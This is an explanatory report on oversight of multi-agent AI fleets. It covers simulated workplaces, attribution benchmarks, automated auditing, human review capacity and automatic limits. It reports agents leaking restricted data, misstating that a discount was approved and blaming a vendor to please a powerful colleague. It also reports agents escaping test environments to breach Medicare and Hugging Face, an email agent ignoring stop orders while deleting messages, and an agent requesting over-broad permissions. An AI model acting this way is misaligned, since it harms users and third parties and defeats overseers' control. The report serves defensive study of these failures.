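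The workplace with specialists reproduced the confused deputy problem without an attacker. An employee's assistant put a legitimate planning question to a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security. The specialist could open a fuller record than the employee was allowed to see. In the 30 human resources runs, the employee never received salaries but did receive a colleague's performance rating in 21. The specialist had a tool for questioning the agent that had delegated the task, but never used it to check what the employee was permitted to see. Its instructions favoured complete answers, and the request arrived without the employee's identity or permissions, so this set-up was also deliberately weak.

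### What made failures more common

The researchers chose difficult settings, so the comparisons between conditions are more informative than the overall rates. In the compensation workplace, warnings from a manager and a performance dashboard raised the share of runs that broke the cap from 70 to 87 per cent.

Deadlines had a larger effect on contract review. An orchestrator had twelve hours to have a contract reviewed and chose among three reviewers based on how each described its abilities. Only the legal agent could open the company's policies, but its instructions led it to quote a turnaround of several days. With the usual settings, the orchestrator passed it over in 23 of 30 runs. When the researchers relaxed the deadline in the orchestrator's brief, the number fell to 6 of 30. All 240 runs used the same contract, so the rates might be quite different for another one.

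In the outage workplace, a change to the company's own software had caused a 47-minute payments failure, but a colleague blamed an outside vendor. Reviewing agents publicly blamed the vendor in 1.7 per cent of runs when the colleague was an intern, and in 20 per cent when the colleague was a vice-president with power over the reviewer. In the vice-president runs, they also opened fewer records before deciding. Those runs were the fastest, averaging 36 minutes, compared with 43 to 44 in the other groups, and missed the fewest deadlines. A company that judged its agents by how quickly they close incidents would have rated the worst investigations highest.

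A smaller experiment tried to separate the effect of the title from that of power over the reviewer. Power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, but the title alone had no such effect. With only 12 runs per group, this result could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

No model did best on every measure. GPT-5.6 Terra bypassed the legal reviewer in only 4 of 24 runs but let restricted data through in 6 of 9. Llama 3.3 70B, a much older model, bypassed the reviewer in 21 of 24 runs but let restricted data through in only 1 of 9. These samples are small for ranking models, but they give a company little reason to think it can solve the problem by picking the right model.

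### How a possible discount became an approved one

In the workplace discount example, no single message contains an obvious lie. Someone proposes an 18 per cent discount for a customer whose contract is up for renewal. In a meeting, a finance manager says that, based on the numbers, he would personally be inclined to support it. Only the pricing committee can approve a discount, and nobody has told it about this one.

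One agent reads a meeting transcript and writes a summary. Other agents, which cannot read the transcript, use the summary to update the customer database, prepare a sales forecast and draft an email. In a run that Ma and colleagues trace, the summary left out that the manager was giving only his own view. The database entry then listed the request as reviewed, and the email told the customer that the discount was approved.

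Ninety-four per cent of the first summaries misstated how firm the manager's view was or where it came from, but only 2 per cent misstated whether anyone had made a decision. Later, in the customer database, 29 per cent of entries got the decision wrong. The database's status field allowed only four values, and none could express that one manager was leaning towards yes and nobody had asked the approver. The note beside it could hold only 200 characters. The insurer's payment form avoids a similar problem by accepting "unknown".

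Later agents caught many of the errors. Incorrect information appeared in 96 runs, and in 60 of them it never reached the customer. More than half of those 60 depended on the one agent that decided whether to send, edit or hold the email. Only 100 of the 150 runs ended with an email to the customer, and 38 per cent of those emails were wrong.

A remedy can also look better than it is because agents send fewer emails. Under the usual settings, 21 of 30 runs ended with an email, and 9 of those emails were wrong. When the researchers removed the time pressure, only 5 emails were wrong, but only 13 were sent, so the share of wrong emails fell only slightly, from 43 to 38 per cent. Another remedy told agents to prefer the less committal version when two records disagreed. With that instruction, 5 of 21 emails were wrong, or 24 per cent. The counts are small, but the second remedy seems better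 because it reduced errors without reducing the number of emails sent.

### Why the cause can be hard to establish

Attribution means establishing which agents and responsible people caused an outcome. Sometimes the necessary record doesn't exist. In the contract workplace, the summary form had no field for the reviewer's identity, which reached the approving agent in only 9 of 240 runs. An investigator with only the approver's files could not tell whether the legal agent or a generalist had checked the contract. Companies that run agents on several platforms may have the same problem, since each platform keeps its own trace.

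Records can also be split between organisations. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from five days of activity. That record covers one intrusion, and an investigator would need OpenAI's traces to learn what task the agents had been given.

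Even with a complete record, it is hard to find the decisive step, which can be defined as the step whose correction would have prevented the outcome. In the discount case, it could be the summary that dropped the manager's caveat, the database entry or the email the agent sent. The earliest error is often a poor choice. Nearly every first summary lost the caveat, yet three-quarters of the runs did not end with a wrong email.

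Researchers have tested whether language models can do this search. The usual starting point is *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), with its Who and When benchmark. TRAIL, a later benchmark, also tests whether models can locate errors in traces. According to Ma and colleagues, both found even strong models unreliable at deciding which agent or step to blame. *World of Workflows* found much the same for broken database rules, even when models had the audit log. Both kinds of test depend on there being a right answer.

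The credit example may not have one. If any of the three agents had paid nothing, the total would have been at most $170, so every payment was decisive by the definition above. The last payment took the total over the limit, but any of the three would have done so if its complaint had arrived last.

Now add a fourth agent that grants $80. The total is $310, and taking away any one grant still leaves at least $220. No grant was decisive any more, although the breach is worse. Looking harder at the trace won't help, because the trace is complete and every step in it was allowed. It makes more sense to ask why nothing kept a running total, which is a question about whoever designed the process. (Whether that person or the company is legally responsible is a separate matter.)

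### Automated diagnosis and repair

EAIR looks for the meeting point where a rule failed, so it doesn't have to blame a single agent. An auditing model receives the trace along with the company's policies, permissions and documents, including documents that no agent opened. For each failure, the model must name the meeting point, the first abnormal step, the harm, and the path from that step to the harm. It must also quote the steps it relies on, and an ordinary program checks that each quotation appears in the trace.

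Ma and colleagues tried this on 100 traces, 44 of which contained the failure the workplace was built to produce. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, found all 44. The same model found 43 when given a simple request to audit the trace, so the structured report hardly improved detection, but it made the findings much easier to check. The quotations and step references held up in 80 of 81 findings, compared with 42 of 87 under the simple request.

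A genuine quotation may still not prove the point, so a person or another model has to judge whether it does. The auditor also reported problems in 33 of the 56 traces without the intended failure. Some of these may be real, since a trace can break more than one rule, but a company would have to examine each one. The choice of auditor also matters, since DeepSeek V4 Pro found all 44 failures too, but Grok 4.20 found only 18.

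Ma and colleagues also gave the auditor 100 traces from other researchers' systems, taken from the collection behind *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, and it reported 29 problems. In one, an agent needed an access token for a single service and asked another agent with wider access, which looked up the passwords for all of the user's accounts. A later step fetched the proper token, but nine passwords were already in the working record and nothing removed them. A check on whether the agents obtained the right token would have missed this.

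After the diagnosis, a second agent changes the workflow and a third reviews the changes. These changes may add a check or a permission, but they may not swap the model, remove an agent, or alter the task or the scoring. The repair for the specialist workplace attached the employee's permissions to the request, so they applied wherever the request went. The repair for the outage report required independent evidence before anyone entered a cause in the official record.

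The researchers then ran each repaired workplace 20 times with one model. The original failure occurred in 3 of the 100 runs, all of them in the discount workplace. This is encouraging, but zero failures in 20 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent. (If the true rate were *p*, the chance of no failures would be (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 0.14.)

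The evidence that the repaired agents still did useful work is weaker in places. In the specialist workplace, an answer counted as a response to the task if it contained at least one expected keyword. In contract review, the repaired workflow correctly escalated all 20 defective contracts, but a workflow that escalated every contract would have got the same score. Repairing one rule also doesn't make a workflow safe in general. Fresh audits of the repaired workplaces found 30 other problems. By the researchers' own assessment, 14 were breaches of related rules, 14 were operational faults and 2 were unconfirmed.

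### The Medicare breach

EAIR's auditor starts with a trace that somebody has chosen to examine, and in practice months can pass before anybody looks. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that weren't public. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Unlike the agents in the credit example, it had no permission for what it did.

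Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament. The dates below are Australian. The breach happened early in the morning there, when it was still 18 June in Europe and America.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
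| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials have been told | 92 |

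The longest delay was the almost eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the incident. The company had evidently kept a usable record, but nobody had searched it for this. OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then took another 29 days to tell the agency, and used an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

Australian government systems did not detect the breach either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's late notice and said the investigation would also ask why the government's systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

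Other discoveries were just as slow. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards.

Detection can be much faster when somebody is watching for the right thing. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California describes an agent that left its test environment on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's report on the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours because nothing stopped it automatically.

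### Testing the whole fleet

Testing agents one at a time would miss the breach in the credit example, as it would the misread invoice. Each complaints agent would pass because it granted an amount within its limit, and no test would check the combined total against the cap.

Single-agent tests are still worth doing. Reid and colleagues cover only failures that need at least two agents, but they treat control of individual agents as the baseline and note that even this is unsolved. Single-agent tests could also catch faults like the billing agent's.

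A whole-system test runs all the agents together on a copy of the company's systems, with invented customers. The insurer could have one customer complain to three agents in the same afternoon and use a program to add up the payments. The test needs to include real working conditions, such as deadlines and targets. Contract review in the simulated workplaces would have looked fairly safe if the researchers had tested it only without a tight deadline.

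Testers can also inject faults, which means planting errors on purpose to see whether anything later in the process stops them. At the insurer, they could change €1,840 to €18,400 in the medical agent's message, delay a ledger update by a minute, or delete the line that names the payee. The errors in EAIR arose on their own, but its results show how much systems can differ in stopping them. The assistants in the specialist workplace received restricted data 73 times and passed it on 70 times, while the discount workplace stopped 60 of 96 errors. A company that knew only how often its agents made mistakes would not know how often those mistakes were stopped.

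Injection is especially useful for rare faults. If the medical agent misplaces a decimal point once in 1,000 claims, the insurer would need about 100,000 ordinary test claims to observe 100 such errors, but it can plant 100 in an afternoon. Injection measures how well the system copes with the error, not how often the error occurs, so the insurer also needs the error's frequency to estimate its losses.

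The method is also limited because testers can only plant faults they have thought of, and a company with 50 agent designs has 1,225 pairs to consider, even before counting groups of three. Each test also needs a rule to check the outcome against. A test that checked only whether each payment matched its invoice would miss the claimant who lost €300 because a payment closed her claim.

### What public counts leave out

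A company trying to learn from other companies' failures will see only some of them, because public databases of AI incidents depend largely on press reports and on what organisations choose to disclose. For a failure to appear in one, somebody has to notice it, connect it to an agent, and be willing to make it public. OpenAI's record in 2026 shows how much can be missed at each of these steps.

KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint of 16 November, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint says OpenAI had by then publicly reported 27 such incidents, about a third of the total if both figures are right.

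The figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and no court has tested them. IBTimes UK points out that they don't mean 80 successful attacks, since an agent can escape its restrictions without breaking into anything. In the statement KPBS quotes, OpenAI doesn't address the number but says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

Other counts use different units. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity". One incident may affect many organisations, and one organisation may be affected several times, so we can't use this number to confirm or refute California's. A database of press stories would give yet another total.

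Some cases became public only because outsiders found them. OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised to publish rules for reporting such behaviour. Fortune (2026) adds that the activity had stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees already knew, which is plausible but unproven. Nolan (2026) reports in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that later in September, outside researchers found further undisclosed attacks, including one on the University of New Mexico.

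Even an independent review may cover only part of an incident. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the Hugging Face breach but set the terms of their review. Fortune reports that the review covered only roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

All of these incidents involved an AI laboratory under intense scrutiny, and most left traces on somebody else's website. An insurer's fleet gets far less attention, and its failures may leave no outside trace. If three agents grant a customer $230, she has no reason to complain and the log contains three successful payments, so the insurer may never discover the failure, let alone report it.

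## Can people review the work of a fleet?

Anyone who looked at all three goodwill grants together would have seen that they exceeded the cap. Many companies rely on a person to notice such problems. That person may approve actions in advance, watch the agents while they work, or read the trace afterwards. How well each approach works depends on how much the reviewer can see and understand, how many decisions arrive per hour, and whether there is still time to stop an action that looks wrong.

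### What a reviewer needs

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study from the American research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) name four conditions for effective oversight. A reviewer must know what the system can and can't do, observe what it is doing, control what it may do, and be able to intervene in time. They argue that makers of agents put most of their effort into intervention, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, partly because a prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. A pause button only helps if the reviewer can tell when to press it.

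Passi and Singh interviewed people who build and use agents, and did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test agents such as Claude Code on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The scientists found the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer.

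This is good evidence that checking outputs isn't enough, but it comes from experts who examined finished runs at their own pace. The laboratory had no fleet, and the study doesn't measure how much each of the four conditions improves a reviewer's success, so the conditions are best treated as a checklist. A claims clerk with less expertise and a queue of payments would probably find the work harder than the scientists did.

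Even a simple task can produce a lot to read. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need about half an hour to read them.

The study also argues that companies leave users to take the blame for failures that others shaped. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT, it assured users that "you're always in control". Passi and Singh call such users "moral crumple zones", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, because they absorb blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose a clerk at the insurer approves the mistaken €18,400 payment. Her name is on the approval, although her screen showed only a claim number and an amount, and somebody else decided how many payments she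 had to approve that day. The evidence is mainly about how companies build and describe their products, so it identifies a risk but doesn't show how often users get blamed.

### How many reviewers does a fleet need?

A fleet's demand for reviewers is easy to estimate. An escalated action is one that the system sends to a person for review.

reviewers needed = agents × actions per hour × share escalated × minutes per review / 60

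A hypothetical fleet of 200 agents, each performing 30 actions an hour, performs 6,000 actions an hour. If the system escalates 2 per cent of them and each review takes three minutes, the company needs six reviewers. If the system escalates 10 per cent, the company needs 30.

| Share escalated | Reviews per hour | Reviewers at 3 minutes each | Reviewers at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 120 | 6 | 60 |
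| 10% | 600 | 30 | 300 |
| 100% | 6,000 | 300 | 3,000 |

These are minimums, enough only if work arrives evenly and nobody takes a break. If the agents run day and night, filling six posts takes about 25 people working 40 hours a week.

Oversight saturation occurs when agents act faster than reviewers can check their actions. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among their safety concerns. A small change can cause it. Suppose a hospital redesigns its invoices and the share of actions escalated to its six reviewers rises from 2 to 3 per cent. The reviewers can clear 120 items an hour but now receive 180. After eight hours, 480 items are waiting, which is four hours of work for the whole team.

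The insurer could let claims wait, escalate less, or give each item less time. Six reviewers keeping up with a 10 per cent escalation rate would have 36 seconds per item. Customers would complain about delays, but escalating less or reviewing faster wouldn't cause any, so managers might not notice that review had become weaker.

### How much do reviewers catch?

Having enough reviewers doesn't guarantee that they catch much. The share of harmful actions caught is a product of two numbers:

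harmful actions caught = share of harmful actions escalated × share of those that reviewers recognise

If the insurer picks 2 per cent of all actions at random for review, even perfect reviewers will catch only 2 per cent of the harmful ones. A good filter might escalate the same number of actions but include 60 per cent of the harmful ones. If reviewers recognise 80 per cent of those, they catch 48 per cent of all harmful actions.

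The best recent estimate of how often people recognise a harmful action is much lower than 80 per cent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. With a recognition rate of 13.6 per cent, the insurer in the example would catch about 8 per cent of harmful actions using the filter.

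Anthropic published this result to justify replacing most of its permission prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in human review looking weak. The testers were also in a test environment and would probably have taken more care with their own files. But the dangerous command was meant to be obvious, and wrong payments are usually harder to spot. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

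In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this alone doesn't prove that people are careless. But they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. Some may prefer another approach, but they must at least have considered the plan. Sixty-two per cent of users have at some point bypassed the permission checks or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Skipping the prompts lowers the first number in the formula as well as the second.

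Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that experienced users supervise agents differently. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action.

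The data support part of this conclusion, since they show people moving from approving actions to interrupting the agent, but they don't show that the interruptions catch dangerous actions. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction, and 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were also watching their own coding sessions, whereas someone responsible for 200 agents can't follow each one closely enough to know when to step in.

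*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two works on supervising machines that long predate language models. Bainbridge (1983) argued that more automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because people lose skills they no longer practise. Mosier and colleagues (1996) found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The paper also cites a newer experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which randomly assigned programmers to learn a new code library with or without AI. Using AI impaired the programmers' understanding and their ability to read and debug code.

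Mosier's result suggests that holding reviewers responsible makes them better. This is compatible with the argument about crumple zones if the reviewer has something to check. A clerk who feels accountable will open the invoice if her screen has a link to it, but without a link, accountability only makes her more anxious.

### When output grows faster than review

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied review over a longer period. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to code that colleagues can check before it takes effect. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed.

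| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, so careful review didn't collapse, but approvals without comment roughly doubled. Across the company, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the share that received a commented review fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The total number of commented reviews therefore probably rose by about two-thirds. But the share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11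 to 32 per cent, which means their number rose about ninefold.

He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the lost review had never caught many errors, or the automated reviewers caught them instead. The measures may also have missed the damage, and the researchers can't rule out hidden defects or code that becomes harder to maintain.

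The study covers one company that was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending for coding tools. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so the size of the effect on output is uncertain. The changes in review are simple trends over time. Still, few studies have followed reviewers for so long while the volume of work grew.

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in public pull requests from 224 organisations. They identified 42 "fleet operators", accounts that each had at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter. In the study's later quarters, people reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of these accounts' pull requests, compared with about 80 per cent of other pull requests without detected AI use.

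The accounts qualified by volume alone, and some may run simple scripts, so this may not be direct evidence about fleets. Their review rate was already about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were common. Among projects that stayed active throughout, the later rate was about 40 per cent, so part of the decline comes from a changing mix of projects. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on all kinds of changes. For changes with no detected AI use, comments per line fell to 46 per cent of their early-2024 level. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that, in its open-source sample, most pull requests a person made with AI closed without an explicit review.

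Weaker review would be riskier for the insurer than for a software company, because the insurer has no automated test for whether a hospital letter supports a payment.

### Making better use of reviewers

Sorting actions by risk and reversibility lets people concentrate on the ones that matter most. Anthropic judged that only 0.8 per cent of nearly a million tool calls from its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In the fleet of 200 agents, that would be 48 actions an hour, which 2.4 reviewers could handle at three minutes per action.

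The insurer shouldn't expect such a low share. Almost half of those tool calls came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo, and Anthropic's own model classified the calls. An action that software can reverse may still have permanent consequences for people. The insurer can reopen the broken-wrist claim, but by then the claimant may have paid €300 she didn't owe, and nobody can make the recipient of a leaked diagnosis forget it. The sorting program also needs each customer's running total, or it would treat each of the three goodwill grants as minor.

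A limit on reviewer load prevents the number of agents from outgrowing the number of reviewers. Rearranging the capacity formula gives the largest fleet that a team can handle:

agents = reviewers × 60 / (actions per hour × share escalated × minutes per review)

Six reviewers can support 200 agents at a 2 per cent escalation rate, but only 40 at 10 per cent. The company could make the other 160 agents wait until the rate falls, which is expensive but makes the shortage of reviewers visible. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also advise deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review. A company might also limit the length of shifts, since recognition in Anthropic's test was so low after 50 prompts. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each item reaches 50 in two and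 a half hours, though nobody has shown that attention falls in the same way at that slower pace.

Better tools for reading traces could make reviews faster and more accurate. Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and showing the few signs that reveal a failure instead of every internal detail. One scientist in their study used a graph to check an analysis of how flies walk. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so he could tell within seconds that something was wrong if the graph's two lines didn't move in opposite directions. The insurer could show the proposed payment beside an image of the invoice, along with a list of other records the payment would change. A clerk would then have a good chance of spotting a proposed payment of €18,400 on an invoice for €1,840.

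Such displays can also mislead. In the fly analysis, the graph would still look plausible if an error shifted every label by one video frame. Passi and Singh warn against relying on the agent's own explanation of its steps, which can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They don't measure how much better displays improve review, so a company would have to find out for itself.

Planting errors is a good way to do that. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, adding the image of a weapon to a picture of a real bag and recording whether the screener reports it. The insurer could put 100 false payment requests into the review queue each month, which would take reviewers five hours to check. If they caught 60, the true recognition rate would probably be between 50 and 70 per cent. If the insurer planted the errors before the sorting program selects what to escalate, the result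 would measure both parts of the formula together.

The planted payments must not be able to go through, even if a reviewer approves them. Anthropic's test ensured this by changing only the text that testers saw. The errors should also resemble real ones, since an absurd amount would make reviewers look more alert than they are. Reviewers who know about the method may pay closer attention, which is useful as long as the insurer keeps planting errors. The results are better used to set workloads than to punish individual clerks, who would then take the blame for the system's failures in the test as well.

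Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the work they are responsible for. In their "comprehension audit", an independent auditor questions the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who must answer without AI help. If nobody can explain an important part, any release that depends on the work has to wait. The audits use samples, so they can detect a widespread problem without covering everything. If a share *p* of the work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is:

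chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 10 per cent, 22 audits give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5 per cent, the same chance requires 45 audits.

Nobody has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues designed them for leading AI laboratories and estimate that a pilot with about 22 audits would take auditors roughly 1,000 hours. At about 45 hours each, the audits would be far too time-consuming for individual claims. They might make sense for the instructions and rules that govern every claim, because misunderstanding one of them can affect thousands of customers.

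### Should companies keep human approval?

The best argument for approval is that the agent has to wait. If the software enforces the wait, a refusal reliably prevents the action, whereas someone who only watches may react too late. A reviewer may also have information that the agents lack, such as a phone call from the claimant that morning, and can object to an action that breaks no written rule. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people do engage when a decision is large enough to be worth thinking about. (Some laws also require human oversight.)

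The opposing argument is that approval creates a record of checking even when nobody has checked. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless. It may even be harmful if managers remove other safeguards because they believe a person is checking every payment. The approval also puts a clerk's name on a decision she had no real chance to assess.

Anthropic's test suggests that routine approval may add little. The automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. People refused only six of those 116. Requiring human approval on top of the automatic check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. People might do better in insurance, where a clerk can have relevant information that is not in the file.

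Approval seems worth keeping for a limited number of serious decisions, if reviewers have the evidence and several minutes to examine it. The case for requiring it for routine actions is weak unless tests with planted errors show that reviewers catch mistakes. A company that has never measured this has little reason to treat approval as a safeguard.

### Noticing a problem is not enough

When agents don't have to wait for approval, the amount of harm reviewers prevent also depends on a third number, which is how often they can stop a harmful action in time once they have noticed and recognised it.

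An incident in February 2026 shows how this can fail. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to manage her email. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and gained her trust. She then used it on her real inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages without asking.

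Yue noticed while it was happening. According to Krebs on Security (2026), her screenshots show her ordering the agent by instant message to stop, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the computer where the agent was working.

Accounts of the damage differ. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Ahmed also reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake", and that the real inbox was too large for the instructions that had worked in the trial. He mentions "compaction effects". Compaction shortens an agent's context when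 it becomes too long, and instructions can get lost as a result.

Yue knew far more about AI than most users and could see what the agent was doing. Her control over it was weak because her instruction to ask first and her order to stop were both messages that worked only if the model followed them. Ending the program or revoking its access to the mailbox would work even if the model ignored instructions.

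The same delay would matter more in a fleet. The 200 agents in the earlier example perform 100 actions a minute, so they would take another 500 actions if a clerk needed five minutes to find someone with the authority to halt them. Passi and Singh recommend that companies decide in advance who may halt agents or revoke their credentials. At the insurer, the clerk who reviews the payments should be one of those people.

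## Which limits can be enforced automatically?

An automatic limit, unlike Yue's order to stop, is enforced by ordinary software outside the model, so it can block an action whatever the model writes. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) makes the same distinction. An instruction in a prompt makes a bad action less likely, but doesn't block the action if the model proposes it anyway. With an automatic limit, however, the software can only enforce a rule that somebody has written precisely and that relies only on facts the software has at that moment.

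### One payment and its checks

In the wrist claim, the orchestrator asks the payments agent to pay €1,840. The insurer should have entered that agent in a registry before first running it. In the design by Kaptein and colleagues, the entry lists the agent's purpose, risk class, owner and tools, along with a hash, a short code that software calculates from the agent's definition. If anyone edits the prompt or adds a tool, the hash changes, and the software refuses to start the agent until someone registers the new version. The owner should be a named person, so that someone is responsible if the agent does something unexpected, even at night.

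The hash stays the same if a model's maker updates the model without renaming it, or if the agent's memory fills with incorrect notes. A registry also does nothing about unregistered agents unless the payment software and the records system block them.

Giving an agent a short-lived credential limits the damage if the credential leaks. For example, a copied key that expires after ten minutes is useless the next day. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, describes a connection of this kind at his employer Railway, which hosts other companies' software and databases. The user picks which projects the agent may reach, and the connection leaves no key on the user's disk. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

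Permissions should shrink each time one agent hands work to another:

permissions(payments agent) ⊆ permissions(orchestrator) ⊆ permissions(claims manager)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The claims manager can open thousands of files and approve large payments, but the orchestrator gets access only to this one claim, and the payments agent can make only one payment of up to €1,840 to an account already on file. An agent that sets its own permissions may choose broader ones than it needs. Anthropic reports that one of its agents, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, chose a role with full control of the whole cloud account, and an automatic check blocked the attempt.

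The payment software makes the last check when the agent tries to move the money. Hours may have passed since the orchestrator delegated the task, so the software checks again that the credential is valid, the claim is open, the amount is within the limit and the account belongs to the claimant. This catches a claim that somebody closed in the meantime. It won't catch the medical agent's misplaced decimal point, because the orchestrator would have set the limit at the same wrong amount, €18,400.

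### Rules about a sequence of actions

All of these checks apply to one action at a time. Suppose the insurer has another agent that prepares account reviews. It is allowed to open client files, write summaries and email outside brokers, because its ordinary work requires all three. The insurer doesn't want it to open a client's file, summarise it and email the summary to a broker who has nothing to do with that client.

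A rule about such a sequence is a path policy. Kaptein and colleagues define policy *j* as a function:

πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The result is the probability that the next action would break the policy, from 0 (certainly fine) to 1 (certainly a violation).

| Input | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent and its registry entry | The account-review agent |
| Pᵢ | The steps completed so far | Opened a client file, wrote a summary |
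| s* | The action the agent proposes next | Email the summary to a broker |
| Σ | A ledger of facts shared across the fleet | Which agents have opened which kinds of data |

Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action. It returns 0 for every email this agent sends, because the agent is allowed to send email.

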